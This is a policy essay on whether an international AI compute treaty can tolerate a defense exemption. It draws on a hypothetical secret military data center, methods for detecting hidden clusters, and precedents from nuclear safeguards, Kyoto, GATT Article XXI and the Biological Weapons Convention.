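Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing a model's weights from leaving a data center and then monitoring that data center closely. This would let inspectors keep track of every copy in use, but they would need access to the data center.

A defense ministry would want to guard the file because a copy in a rival's hands would end its advantage. It would have less reason to do so if the government wanted its companies to profit from the model, and a capable foreign spy could still steal a copy. If the treaty's members later ended the exemption, Norland could open Site K and let inspectors count every chip, but the inspectors would have no reliable way to find every copy of the model.

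## Could other states detect the project?

Norland's defense exemption would keep inspectors out of Site K, but other countries could still gather information from satellites, spies and employees who leak. The Manhattan Project, the obvious precedent for hiding a government project this large, stayed secret from Germany and the American public but not from the Soviet Union.

### The Manhattan Project's secrecy

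Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts the project's cost at about $2 billion in 1945 dollars, a little under 1% of US spending on the war. At its peak it took 0.4% of GDP, which Berg and Ho calculate would be about $122 billion a year today. Employment peaked at 125,310 in 1944, but turnover was high. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workers had to be replaced every month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, or one American in 250.

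The Manhattan Project used less electricity than its reputation suggests. The National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* repeats a claim that the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, consumed one-seventh of the country's electricity. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed checked the records and found the true share was about 0.9% in August 1945, the peak month, when Oak Ridge drew an average of 269 megawatts. The Colossus 2 data center has more than four times as much power. At Colossus 2's rate of power use per H100-equivalent, Oak Ridge's electricity would run about 320,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as Site K has.

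The public learned of the Manhattan Project on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Americans were astounded that their government had secretly built an operation comparable in size to the car industry. Most of the project's workers hadn't known its purpose either. Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* quotes a man who asked at his Oak Ridge job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret.

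Half a million people knew that the sites existed, but very few knew their purpose. A defense exemption would put Site K in much the same position.

Germany seems to have learned almost nothing about the Manhattan Project. The best evidence in Wellerstein (2013), *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, is a list of questions that Germany sent in early 1945 to an agent in the United States whom the FBI secretly controlled. The questions covered heavy water and the design of uranium rods, but not uranium enrichment. Whoever wrote them evidently didn't know that huge reactors were already running at Hanford without heavy water. Some German officials may have had fragments of information that never reached the scientists, who had little reason to check because they believed they were ahead of everyone else.

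The Soviet Union was much better informed. Within days of Britain's 1941 decision to begin bomb research, an informant in the British civil service had told Moscow about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov worked out that the Americans must have a nuclear program, because nobody was publishing on the subject or citing his own discovery. Gibson's *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (2025) recounts that at least four spies worked inside the Los Alamos laboratory, and that investigators' evidence against one of them became public only in 2019. The most useful was probably the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Los Alamos National Laboratory says he knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki.

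The United States worked hard to keep the Manhattan Project secret. The Federation of American Scientists cites an official history in which one counterintelligence agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. These precautions kept out Germany, which had compromised spy networks and little curiosity about the project, but failed against the Soviet Union, which had well-placed insiders. The United States and China would both be looking hard for each other's AGI projects, and they have satellites, which no country had in 1945.

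### What does a large AI project expose?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centers. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Each can be evaded. For example, a government could put the data center underground, release its heat into a lake, or buy chips through shell companies. Wasil and colleagues expect the methods to cover one another's gaps, but don't estimate how likely any method is to catch a violator.

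Chip purchases are fairly easy to trace. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million. The buyers used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies. Outsiders were able to find even this small a purchase in contract records. A defense ministry would be less likely to publish its contracts, but a frontier cluster needs more than a thousand times as many chips, which should make the purchase harder to hide.

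Records also show who owns most of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to their owners. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and ten times the size of Site K. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI had found the buildings that held only about 15% of them, although it was looking only for large sites.

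The buildings that house the chips are hard to disguise because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Smaller clusters look much more ordinary, but at that scale the cooling usually requires towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

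| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else is it common? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt threshold largely on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is encouraging for large sites, but it was a single test and included no data centers that had been concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

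Satellite monitoring alone could not enforce the draft treaties' limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass it in about a month and would be too small to stand out. A training run the size of Grok 4's would be easier to detect, since it needs a cluster far above the size at which a data center begins to stand out. Detection will slowly get harder as chips become more efficient, because satellite images show cooling equipment, and each megawatt of cooling will support more computation.

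Electricity records are of limited help in detecting a secret project. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but that load could also come from a paper mill, a hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine. Some cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the power company's cooperation, or a spy there, to get the records. A project can avoid the grid by generating its own power, but the generators may be visible. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI tracked the gas turbines and batteries at Colossus 2. For the number of working chips, Epoch AI relied partly on Elon Musk's posts, and a secret project would not publish that kind of information.

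Specialist staff are another clue. If a few hundred well-known AI researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, other states might notice, just as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. That silence was easier to interpret because nuclear physicists had previously published openly, whereas AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. An AI project could also employ far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, and so have fewer potential informants. But one informant like Klaus Fuchs, who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, would be enough, because an insider can reveal what the chips are for, and satellites and customs records can't.

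### How much could a government hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a country actively tried to conceal a site, other states couldn't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress that this range is very uncertain. They consider only what is technically possible and leave out legal barriers, national sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

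*Additional research for Plan A*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimates how much computing power China could divert under Plan A, the group's proposed deal between the United States and China. The estimate assumes that China starts a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal, and that the United States also carries out its side competently. The group is 80% confident that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation. Of the chips sold by the end of 2025, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents.

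These are the forecasters' best guesses, and they say intuitions differed within their team, but the estimate agrees fairly well with Koopmanschap and Barten's. *Introducing Plan A* describes the same work more optimistically, as a plan to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers, and the rest would be traced through the sellers' customer records. Both descriptions are fair, but the missing 1.5% could be three times the size of Site K.

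Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, partly because tracking would still work if a government spread a training run over many small sites, such as clusters of about 5,000 chips that might each look too small to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise think that tracking new chips is feasible with today's supply chain, and that enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips that already exist.

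A defense exemption also undermines chip tracking, because Norland would no longer need to smuggle chips or bury its data center. It could openly order 100,000 chips, build Site K above ground in plain view, and tell anyone who asked that the project was military.

### Finding the building and proving the violation

Under a treaty without an exemption, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, finding an undeclared cluster is usually enough to prove a violation. Suppose a foreign satellite photographs Site K and an analyst can show that it holds even a few thousand AI chips. If Site K isn't on the register, Norland has broken the treaty, whether the chips are training an AGI or forecasting the weather.

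If Norland may leave military sites off the register, the same photograph shows only that it has a military data center, so the accuser has to prove what the chips are doing.

Arms control analysts know from nuclear weapons that they can find a site without knowing what is in it. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, an analyst using public sources revealed a field of missile silos under construction near Hami, China, in July 2021. But a picture of a closed silo doesn't show whether there is a missile in it. A data center is even harder to monitor, because the same chips can switch from analyzing satellite images to a forbidden training run in an afternoon, without anyone moving equipment.

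There are better ways to establish what chips are doing, but most of them require access. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what they run
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, whose readings inspectors compare with the declared work
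- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. The technical layers still need a lot of research before they could withstand a determined state. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower program, for instance, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The scheme is designed to detect thousands of chips running for months, so it might miss a short run just above a low compute limit.

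If Norland can refuse inspection and disclosure at Site K, it can refuse the chip features, devices, sensors and interviews. It can also threaten whistleblowers with prison for revealing military secrets. Other states would then have to rely on their intelligence agencies and on anyone willing to risk talking to them. Baker and colleagues note that other countries have trouble checking what an intelligence agency tells them. An agency with a source inside Site K may be certain that Norland is cheating but unable to convince anyone else without exposing the source.

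The loss of access matters because a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in what the operator has declared as inference, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results at the same moments, which gives the power use a regular rhythm. An algorithm can detect that rhythm even when the operator tries to disguise it. Of the many disguises tested, only varying the amount of real work in each cycle made the algorithm less effective.

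In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought power readings would probably be a poor way to identify training by a determined state, so this is progress. The meter would also intrude little, since it doesn't read code or data. But someone has to install it at the site, and the exemption lets Norland refuse. A detected training run would not necessarily be a violation either, because the ministry may lawfully train small models. At Site K that explanation would soon become implausible, since the full cluster could pass the limit in seven hours.

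### How much does a suspicious site prove?

An example with invented numbers shows how an exemption weakens the evidence. A foreign intelligence service thinks there is a 10% chance that Norland has a covert AGI project. Then its satellites find a large military data center. If Norland had such a project, there would be a 60% chance of finding a site like this. (The project might otherwise be underground, or spread over many smaller sites.)

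Suppose first that the treaty has no exemption. Governments without a project then have little reason to keep an undeclared site, and the service would find one in only 2% of those cases. Out of 1,000 hypothetical Norlands, 100 have a project, and the service finds an undeclared site in 60 of them. It also finds one in 18 of the 900 without a project. If the service finds a site, the chance that Norland has a project is therefore 60 out of 78, or 77%.

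Now suppose that the treaty exempts military sites and that armed forces commonly build them, so a site is found in 40% of the innocent cases, or 360 of the 900. Of the 420 cases where a site is found, 60 then involve a project, or 14%.

| Treaty | Sites with a project | Sites without one | Chance that a site means a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| Exemption, and such sites are ordinary | 60 | 360 | 14% |

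The same satellite image raises the service's estimate from 10% to 77% in one case but only to 14% in the other, because the exemption has given innocent governments a reason to own the same kind of building. To get from 14% to 77%, the service would need more evidence that was 20 times as likely to turn up if the project existed as if it didn't. A detailed report from a trusted insider might be that strong, but another satellite image would not be.

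An exemption might make a government with a project more willing to build in the open, so that the service finds a site in 90% of those cases instead of 60%. That would raise the chance of a project only from 14% to 20%. The size of the site matters more. If the data center held a million H100-equivalents and only 5% of innocent governments had a military site that large, there would be 45 innocent sites for every 60 belonging to governments with a project, and the chance of a project would be 57%. An exemption is therefore most useful for hiding a project when its site resembles other governments' military sites.

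An exemption would also make finding no site slightly less reassuring. Without an exemption, finding no site would lower the chance of a project from 10% to about 4%. With one, the chance would fall only to about 7%, because many governments without a project would have a visible site.

### The danger of false alarms

Intelligence services can know that a rival has a project and still overestimate or underestimate its progress. Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided an atomic bomb was unlikely to succeed, yet the leaders of the Manhattan Project still feared that Germany would build one. According to Houghton, American intelligence discovered only in 1944 that the Germans would not have a bomb in time for the war. It then underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting the first Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest, which was almost four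 years too late.

In the example with the exemption, 360 of the 420 visible sites are not AGI projects. A foreign government that treated every one as an AGI project would be wrong six times out of seven. If it responded with the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, it would usually be attacking a legitimate military facility. Site K might be processing images that Norland uses to watch for missile launches, and Norland could easily mistake a sudden failure there for the start of a war.

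Accusations alone could cause a crisis. A foreign government might demand to see inside Site K, and Norland might refuse because the building holds secrets unrelated to AGI. Officials who already suspected an AGI project would see the refusal as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that a country that won't cooperate has something to hide. Under a defense exemption, governments would have a right to refuse, and both innocent and guilty ones would use it, so the accuser would learn very little from a refusal.

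This is also an argument against having no exemption. If the treaty required registration of every military cluster, other states could mistake a forgotten research machine or a secret intelligence center for an AGI project. In the first version of the example, 18 of the 78 governments caught with an undeclared site have no AGI project. Those 18 have still broken the treaty, but bombing their sites on the assumption that they were building an AGI would be a terrible mistake.

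A cautious government could wait for stronger evidence, such as a second insider's account or a copy of the training code. It would then attack fewer sites by mistake, but a real project could finish a frontier training run in the meantime.

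## What happened when earlier treaties exempted military activity?

Governments have obtained military or security exemptions in agreements on nuclear material, greenhouse gases and trade, but not in every agreement. The 1993 chemical weapons treaty lets inspectors into military sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

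A government abuses a treaty exemption by using it to do what the treaty was meant to prevent. But even honest use can make other countries suspicious. Their suspicion can damage the treaty, though it isn't evidence that anyone cheated.

The table includes the biological weapons ban for contrast, because the ban has no military exemption and the Soviet Union still broke it on a huge scale.

| Agreement | What is exempt? | Who decides? | Who has used it? | Abuse or distrust? | Did it defeat the purpose? |
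|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, paragraph 14 | Material in permitted military uses, such as submarine fuel | The state picks the use; inspectors negotiate the procedures | Nobody yet | Distrust | No |
| US Additional Protocol | Activities of direct national security significance | The United States | The United States | No known abuse | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | Fuel for international transport; UN-authorized operations | Negotiators set the scope; governments compile the figures | Countries with forces abroad | Missing data | No |
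| GATT Article XXI | Security measures in listed circumstances | Disputed | Many countries, including Russia and the United States | Rulings against the United States, which rejects them | It weakened the rules |
| Biological weapons ban | Nothing, but defensive work is lawful | Each government, in practice | The Soviet Union used peaceful and defensive work as cover | A proven violation | The violation did, for almost two decades |

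### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. But the NPT bans only explosive uses of that material and requires safeguards only on peaceful ones. A submarine's reactor is military but not explosive, so the treaty neither bans it nor requires safeguards on it.

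Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, set out in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), deals with this gap. Suppose Norland has no nuclear weapons and wants to fuel a submarine with uranium that is under safeguards. It must tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that it hasn't promised to use this uranium only for peaceful purposes, and that it won't put the uranium into weapons while safeguards are off. Norland and the IAEA then agree on when safeguards will stop and restart. Norland must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

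The IAEA's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Norland therefore decides alone whether to have a submarine, and the IAEA can negotiate only over how to track the fuel.

This was deliberate. According to Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA's director general had proposed that its Board of Governors approve each arrangement, but countries on the drafting committee objected that no member should be able to block a use that the NPT allowed. According to Rockwood (2017), a former IAEA lawyer, in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, the director general told Australia in 1978 that his staff must still report any such arrangement to the Board, which would take "the appropriate action". Governments are still arguing about what action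 would be appropriate.

Canada came close to using paragraph 14 in the late 1980s. It planned to send uranium, in a compound ready for enrichment, to a nuclear-armed country that would enrich it and build it into a submarine reactor. One Canadian option was to end safeguards before the uranium left Canada. The IAEA's staff wanted to end them as late as possible, after the finished fuel had arrived. But Canada was also considering a direct deal between the two militaries that would bypass paragraph 14, so the staff agreed to offer early withdrawal as a fallback. Canada then gave up on the submarines. The episode suggests that inspectors have little bargaining power when a government can plausibly claim that it doesn't need their agreement.

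No state is known to have completed a paragraph 14 arrangement in more than 50 years. The absence of abuse is therefore very little evidence that exemptions are safe.

The known failures of nuclear safeguards occurred outside paragraph 14's military exemption. Baker found that older safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and the IAEA disclosed in 2004 that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in unreported experiments.

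### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

Three countries without nuclear weapons now want nuclear-powered submarines. Australia plans to acquire eight under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with the United States and Britain. The submarines' fuel would be uranium enriched to at least 93%, which is weapons grade. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb. A circular critical of the deal, which the IAEA distributed, put the total at 4 tonnes, enough for 160 bombs. An earlier circular, also distributed by the IAEA, put it at "two or more tonnes", enough for at least 80.

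Australia would have trouble turning this fuel into bombs. The reactors are due to arrive as complete welded units that never need refueling, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. To get at the uranium, it would have to cut open a reactor, lose the use of a submarine, and process the fuel in a plant it has promised not to have. Rauf (2026) asks in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* whether a later government could reverse those promises. It could, but other countries would probably notice a new processing plant.

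Brazil is building its own submarine and intends to fuel it with low-enriched uranium, which it would have to enrich much further for a bomb, but it has enrichment plants. The concern could be Australia's fuel or Brazil's facilities, so the two programs need different checks.

Brazil also denies that it is using a military exemption. Its 1991 agreement with Argentina defines propulsion as a peaceful use of nuclear energy, even in a submarine. At the two countries' request, their joint safeguards agreement refers to "special procedures" instead of using the standard language about withdrawing material. Brazil (2026) told the NPT's review conference in May that it had been negotiating these procedures since 2022, and that they would protect sensitive information while letting the IAEA confirm that nobody had diverted the fuel. The two versions have much the same effect, but the change of wording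 shows how a government can put a military activity in a more acceptable category without changing the activity.

South Korea is the newest case. The United States approved its submarine plan in November 2025, and in September 2026 Seoul formally told the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). At the Board's meeting on November 18, China objected that the Board and all IAEA members, not just the agency and Seoul, should decide how to monitor the fuel. Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports that the United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate. Nobody has yet settled who will supply the fuel.

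China had made the same complaint about AUKUS for years. In April 2025 it held a workshop in Vienna, and the IAEA circulated China's summary as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025). The summary lists questions that participants thought were still open, including who has the right to interpret the exemption, what counts as a permitted military activity, and who decides which information is classified. Some participants also complained that the IAEA had changed its own glossary. In an earlier edition, staff would submit an arrangement to the Board "for prior approval", but in the 2022 edition they only report it.

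The AUKUS countries deny wanting to avoid scrutiny. In *Agenda item 11*, a June 2026 statement issued through the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, they said the IAEA would be able to confirm that Australia had not diverted any declared material or misused any declared site. They also support sending the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", a phrase that doesn't specify whether the Board could reject it.

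China has strategic reasons to oppose more American-designed submarines in the Pacific, so its objections aren't a neutral measure of the risk. But Rauf, who used to coordinate verification policy at the IAEA, also calls the exemption a loophole and warns that thousands of kilograms of uranium could end up outside safeguards. Both objections are about what might happen. So far, the exemption has led to distrust and diplomatic work, but no known diversion of nuclear material.

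This experience applies in part to AI compute. The same chips can process radar images or train an AGI, just as the same uranium can fuel a submarine or a bomb, and in both cases the state has military secrets unrelated to the treaty. But paragraph 14 lifts only an inspection duty and the weapon remains forbidden, whereas exempting "defense" from an entire compute treaty could permit the forbidden training run itself.

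Past use is also harder to check for chips than for uranium. Inspectors can measure uranium before it enters a reactor and again when it comes back, and a missing quantity would be evidence of diversion. If Norland took 100,000 chips out of the treaty for a year and then returned them, inspectors could count them all, but the count would not show what the chips had computed.

### The American national security exclusion

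The NPT allows five countries to have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and doesn't require them to accept safeguards. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson nevertheless offered to open American nuclear sites to inspectors, largely because West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage. He excluded activities with "direct national security significance".

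The same phrase appears in the American Additional Protocol, in force since 2009. An additional protocol gives the IAEA more information and easier access to places a country hasn't declared as nuclear sites than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. The IAEA adopted the model for these protocols in 1997, after inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden.

The exclusion applies wherever the protocol would give inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance, or to associated locations and information. The United States decides what qualifies. It may offer managed access, which is inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, or it may refuse access.

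Even with this broad exclusion, the United States accepted more than Russia, China, Britain and France did. It accepted the whole model protocol for all but the excluded activities, while the other four accepted narrower versions that mostly cover their nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. The exclusion arguably made the wider agreement possible, because the Senate would probably not have approved one that opened nuclear weapons laboratories to foreign inspectors.

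There is no public evidence that the United States has abused the exclusion, and it is hard to see what abuse would look like, since the NPT already lets it build nuclear weapons. A secret American weapons site wouldn't defeat the purpose of the inspections, which is mainly to show that American companies accept the same burdens as their foreign competitors, or of the reports, which help the IAEA follow nuclear trade.

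A compute treaty would be different because the United States would be one of the main countries it was meant to restrain. In that case, the Additional Protocol's wording would exclude the activity that other members most wanted to see. The wording is an obvious model for American negotiators, who could point out that the Senate has accepted it before, but its good record comes from a treaty that requires much less of the United States.

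### Military emissions

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialized countries and exempted only some military emissions. Fuel that an army burned at home normally counted toward the national total. The conference that adopted the protocol excluded two categories from national totals: emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter, and emissions from fuel for international shipping and aviation. Countries had to report both separately. The United States has used the shipping and aviation category for fuel that its forces burn on international voyages and flights.

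The Defense Department had pressed for these rules. In early 1998 the chief American negotiator, Stuart Eizenstat, told the Senate that the United States had obtained everything the military considered necessary. Other countries had accepted an exemption partly to accommodate the United States, which then never ratified the protocol. Anyone who offers a defense exemption to bring the United States into a compute treaty faces the same danger.

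The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no provisions specific to the military. Members must compile national inventories of their emissions, but they have no clear duty to publish a complete figure for their armed forces, so full military reporting is voluntary in practice. The reporting guidelines have a category that can include military fuel, but many governments leave it blank, combine the fuel with other uses or treat the details as confidential.

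Estimates of military emissions are rough as a result. *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2022), by Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimates that armed forces account for about 5.5% of the world total, with a range of 3.3% to 7%. That figure includes emissions from the factories that supply armies, which governments generally count under industry, and from fuel burned at home, which may be counted in the national total under another heading. The share missing from all national totals must therefore be smaller, but nobody can say by how much without the data that governments withhold.

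This is evidence that governments reported poorly, not that they used their armies to get around the climate rules. A country that missed its Kyoto target could hardly have met it by transferring power plants and steelworks to its military. The climate treaties have had much larger problems than their treatment of the military, including the American refusal to join Kyoto and the lack of binding cuts for developing countries such as China.

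The comparison between emissions and compute is weakest for small exemptions. The climate responds to the sum of everyone's emissions, so leaving out 1% of them causes roughly 1% of the harm. With a compute limit, one forbidden run may be enough to cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent. An exemption that hid 5.5% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would cover about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 11 clusters the size of Norland's Site K.

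When a treaty lets governments withhold military figures or report them only as part of a larger category, outsiders struggle to establish even how much is hidden. A compute treaty would have the same problem if it made reporting military chips voluntary.

### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947 and now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), limits tariffs and other trade barriers. Article XXI lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and military supplies, or is taken during "war or other emergency in international relations". A country can also withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm those interests.

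The drafters saw the risk in 1947, when an American delegate said the exception had to allow real security measures without being so broad that countries could use it for commercial ones. Sweden tested how broad it was in 1975 by restricting shoe imports on the grounds that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Other countries were doubtful, and Sweden dropped the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in 1977.

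For decades no WTO panel ruled on what Article XXI meant. The main dispute is over how much of the article the phrase "which it considers" applies to. The United States reads the whole exception as self-judging, so a panel must stop its review once a country invokes it. Under the other reading, a country has wide freedom to decide what its security requires, but a panel can check whether one of the three circumstances the article lists exists.

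A panel chose the second reading in April 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on the way to countries such as Kazakhstan. The panel held that the existence of an emergency is a fact it can examine. If a country could simply declare an emergency, the list of circumstances would limit nothing. A country must also act in good faith, and its measures must have at least a plausible connection to the security interest it names.

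Russia still won, because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency, regardless of who was responsible. The awkward result is that a government that attacks its neighbor can then rely on the emergency it caused. Outside review limited the exception but did not help Ukraine.

President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum in 2018, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each challenged them at the World Trade Organization, and the panels ruled against the United States in December 2022. They found that a worldwide surplus of steel and aluminum was not serious enough to count as an emergency in international relations, so Article XXI did not justify the tariffs.

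This is the best evidence here that a government stretched a security exemption to cover something else. Other evidence is that Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote in 2018 that the military needed only about 3% of American steel and aluminum production. He worried about the effect of tariffs on allies, but he also agreed that unfairly traded imports could harm national security. The panels found that the exception didn't apply, but they did not need to decide whether the United States had acted in bad faith, so their findings don't prove a deliberate pretext.

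The Biden administration rejected the rulings and said the WTO had no authority to second-guess a country's security decisions. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. The rulings therefore never took legal effect. In 2025 Trump raised both tariffs to 50% for most countries.

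Article XXI has weakened the trade rules without destroying them. Countries cut tariffs for decades with the exception in place, partly because each knew that others could copy any excuse it used. They could also retaliate. When the American metal tariffs began, China, Canada and the European Union put tariffs on American goods.

Retaliation works fairly well against tariffs because importers know the rate and the day it takes effect, and a government can lower it again. An exempt training run would be secret, and nobody could reverse it once copies of the model existed. A compute treaty with the same exception would therefore face the same dispute about who decides, with less public evidence and a weaker remedy.

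The American position applies more directly to AI compute limits. The United States has insisted, under presidents of both parties, that no international body may review its national security claims. If a treaty relied on a panel to keep its defense exemption narrow, Washington would probably reject the panel's authority, at least when the panel ruled against it.

### A violation without an exemption

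The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no exemption for armed forces. It bans germs and toxins whose type or quantity can't be justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An army may grow a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not tonnes of it for bombs. Each government is the first judge of its own work, and the convention provides for no routine inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

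The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of three governments that kept its official copies. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that looked like a civilian biotechnology organization. Biopreparat did some real work on vaccines and other medicines. The defense ministry secretly paid for much of the rest of its work, which included making bacteria resistant to antibiotics and preparing factories to produce germs for weapons in wartime. Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat and its connected military laboratories.

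Other countries had clues about the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not get into the site. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

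American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They found equipment and production capacity that seemed far beyond the needs of vaccine research, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Russia later stopped cooperating on visits, and foreign inspectors never gained access to its main military laboratories.

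Biopreparat violated a treaty outright rather than abusing an exemption. The Soviet Union had promised not to do this work, and relied on secrecy, civilian cover and the lack of inspections. The case suggests that leaving out a defense exemption would not be enough to make a compute treaty safe. The 2023 draft treaty that bans "civilian or military" training above its limit but postpones most arrangements for inspection has a similar weakness.

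Permitted defensive work can also create distrust when it is unclear whether the work violates a treaty. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported on secret American projects to study biological threats. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercial parts and was planning to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The government called all of this defensive, but some arms control experts thought the bomblet violated the treaty. Two months earlier, the United States had rejected a draft inspection agreement, in part because it thought inspections would expose its biodefense work and companies' secrets without reliably catching cheaters.

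AI work, like biological research, can serve defense or attack, and model weights and vials of germs are both easy to carry away. But frontier training needs much more distinctive equipment than biological work does, so a large AI cluster is much harder to disguise than a weapons program that a laboratory hides behind ordinary fermentation tanks.

Not having an exemption did have some value. After the Sverdlovsk leak, the Soviet Union had to invent a story about contaminated meat, because producing anthrax for weapons would have violated its treaty commitment. Under a treaty that exempted military biology, it could have admitted that the site was a military laboratory and refused to answer further questions.

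## Does any defense exemption defeat a compute limit?

The nuclear, climate and trade agreements all survived their military exemptions. Some supporters of a compute limit doubt that it could survive one, because a single training run above the limit might cause the disaster that the limit exists to prevent. Their argument is very strong against an open-ended exemption, but weaker as a case against every possible exemption.

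### The argument in four premises

- The danger of a training run depends on the run, not on who owns the chips.
- States are the actors best able to exceed the limit.
- Other countries can't check what happens at exempt sites.
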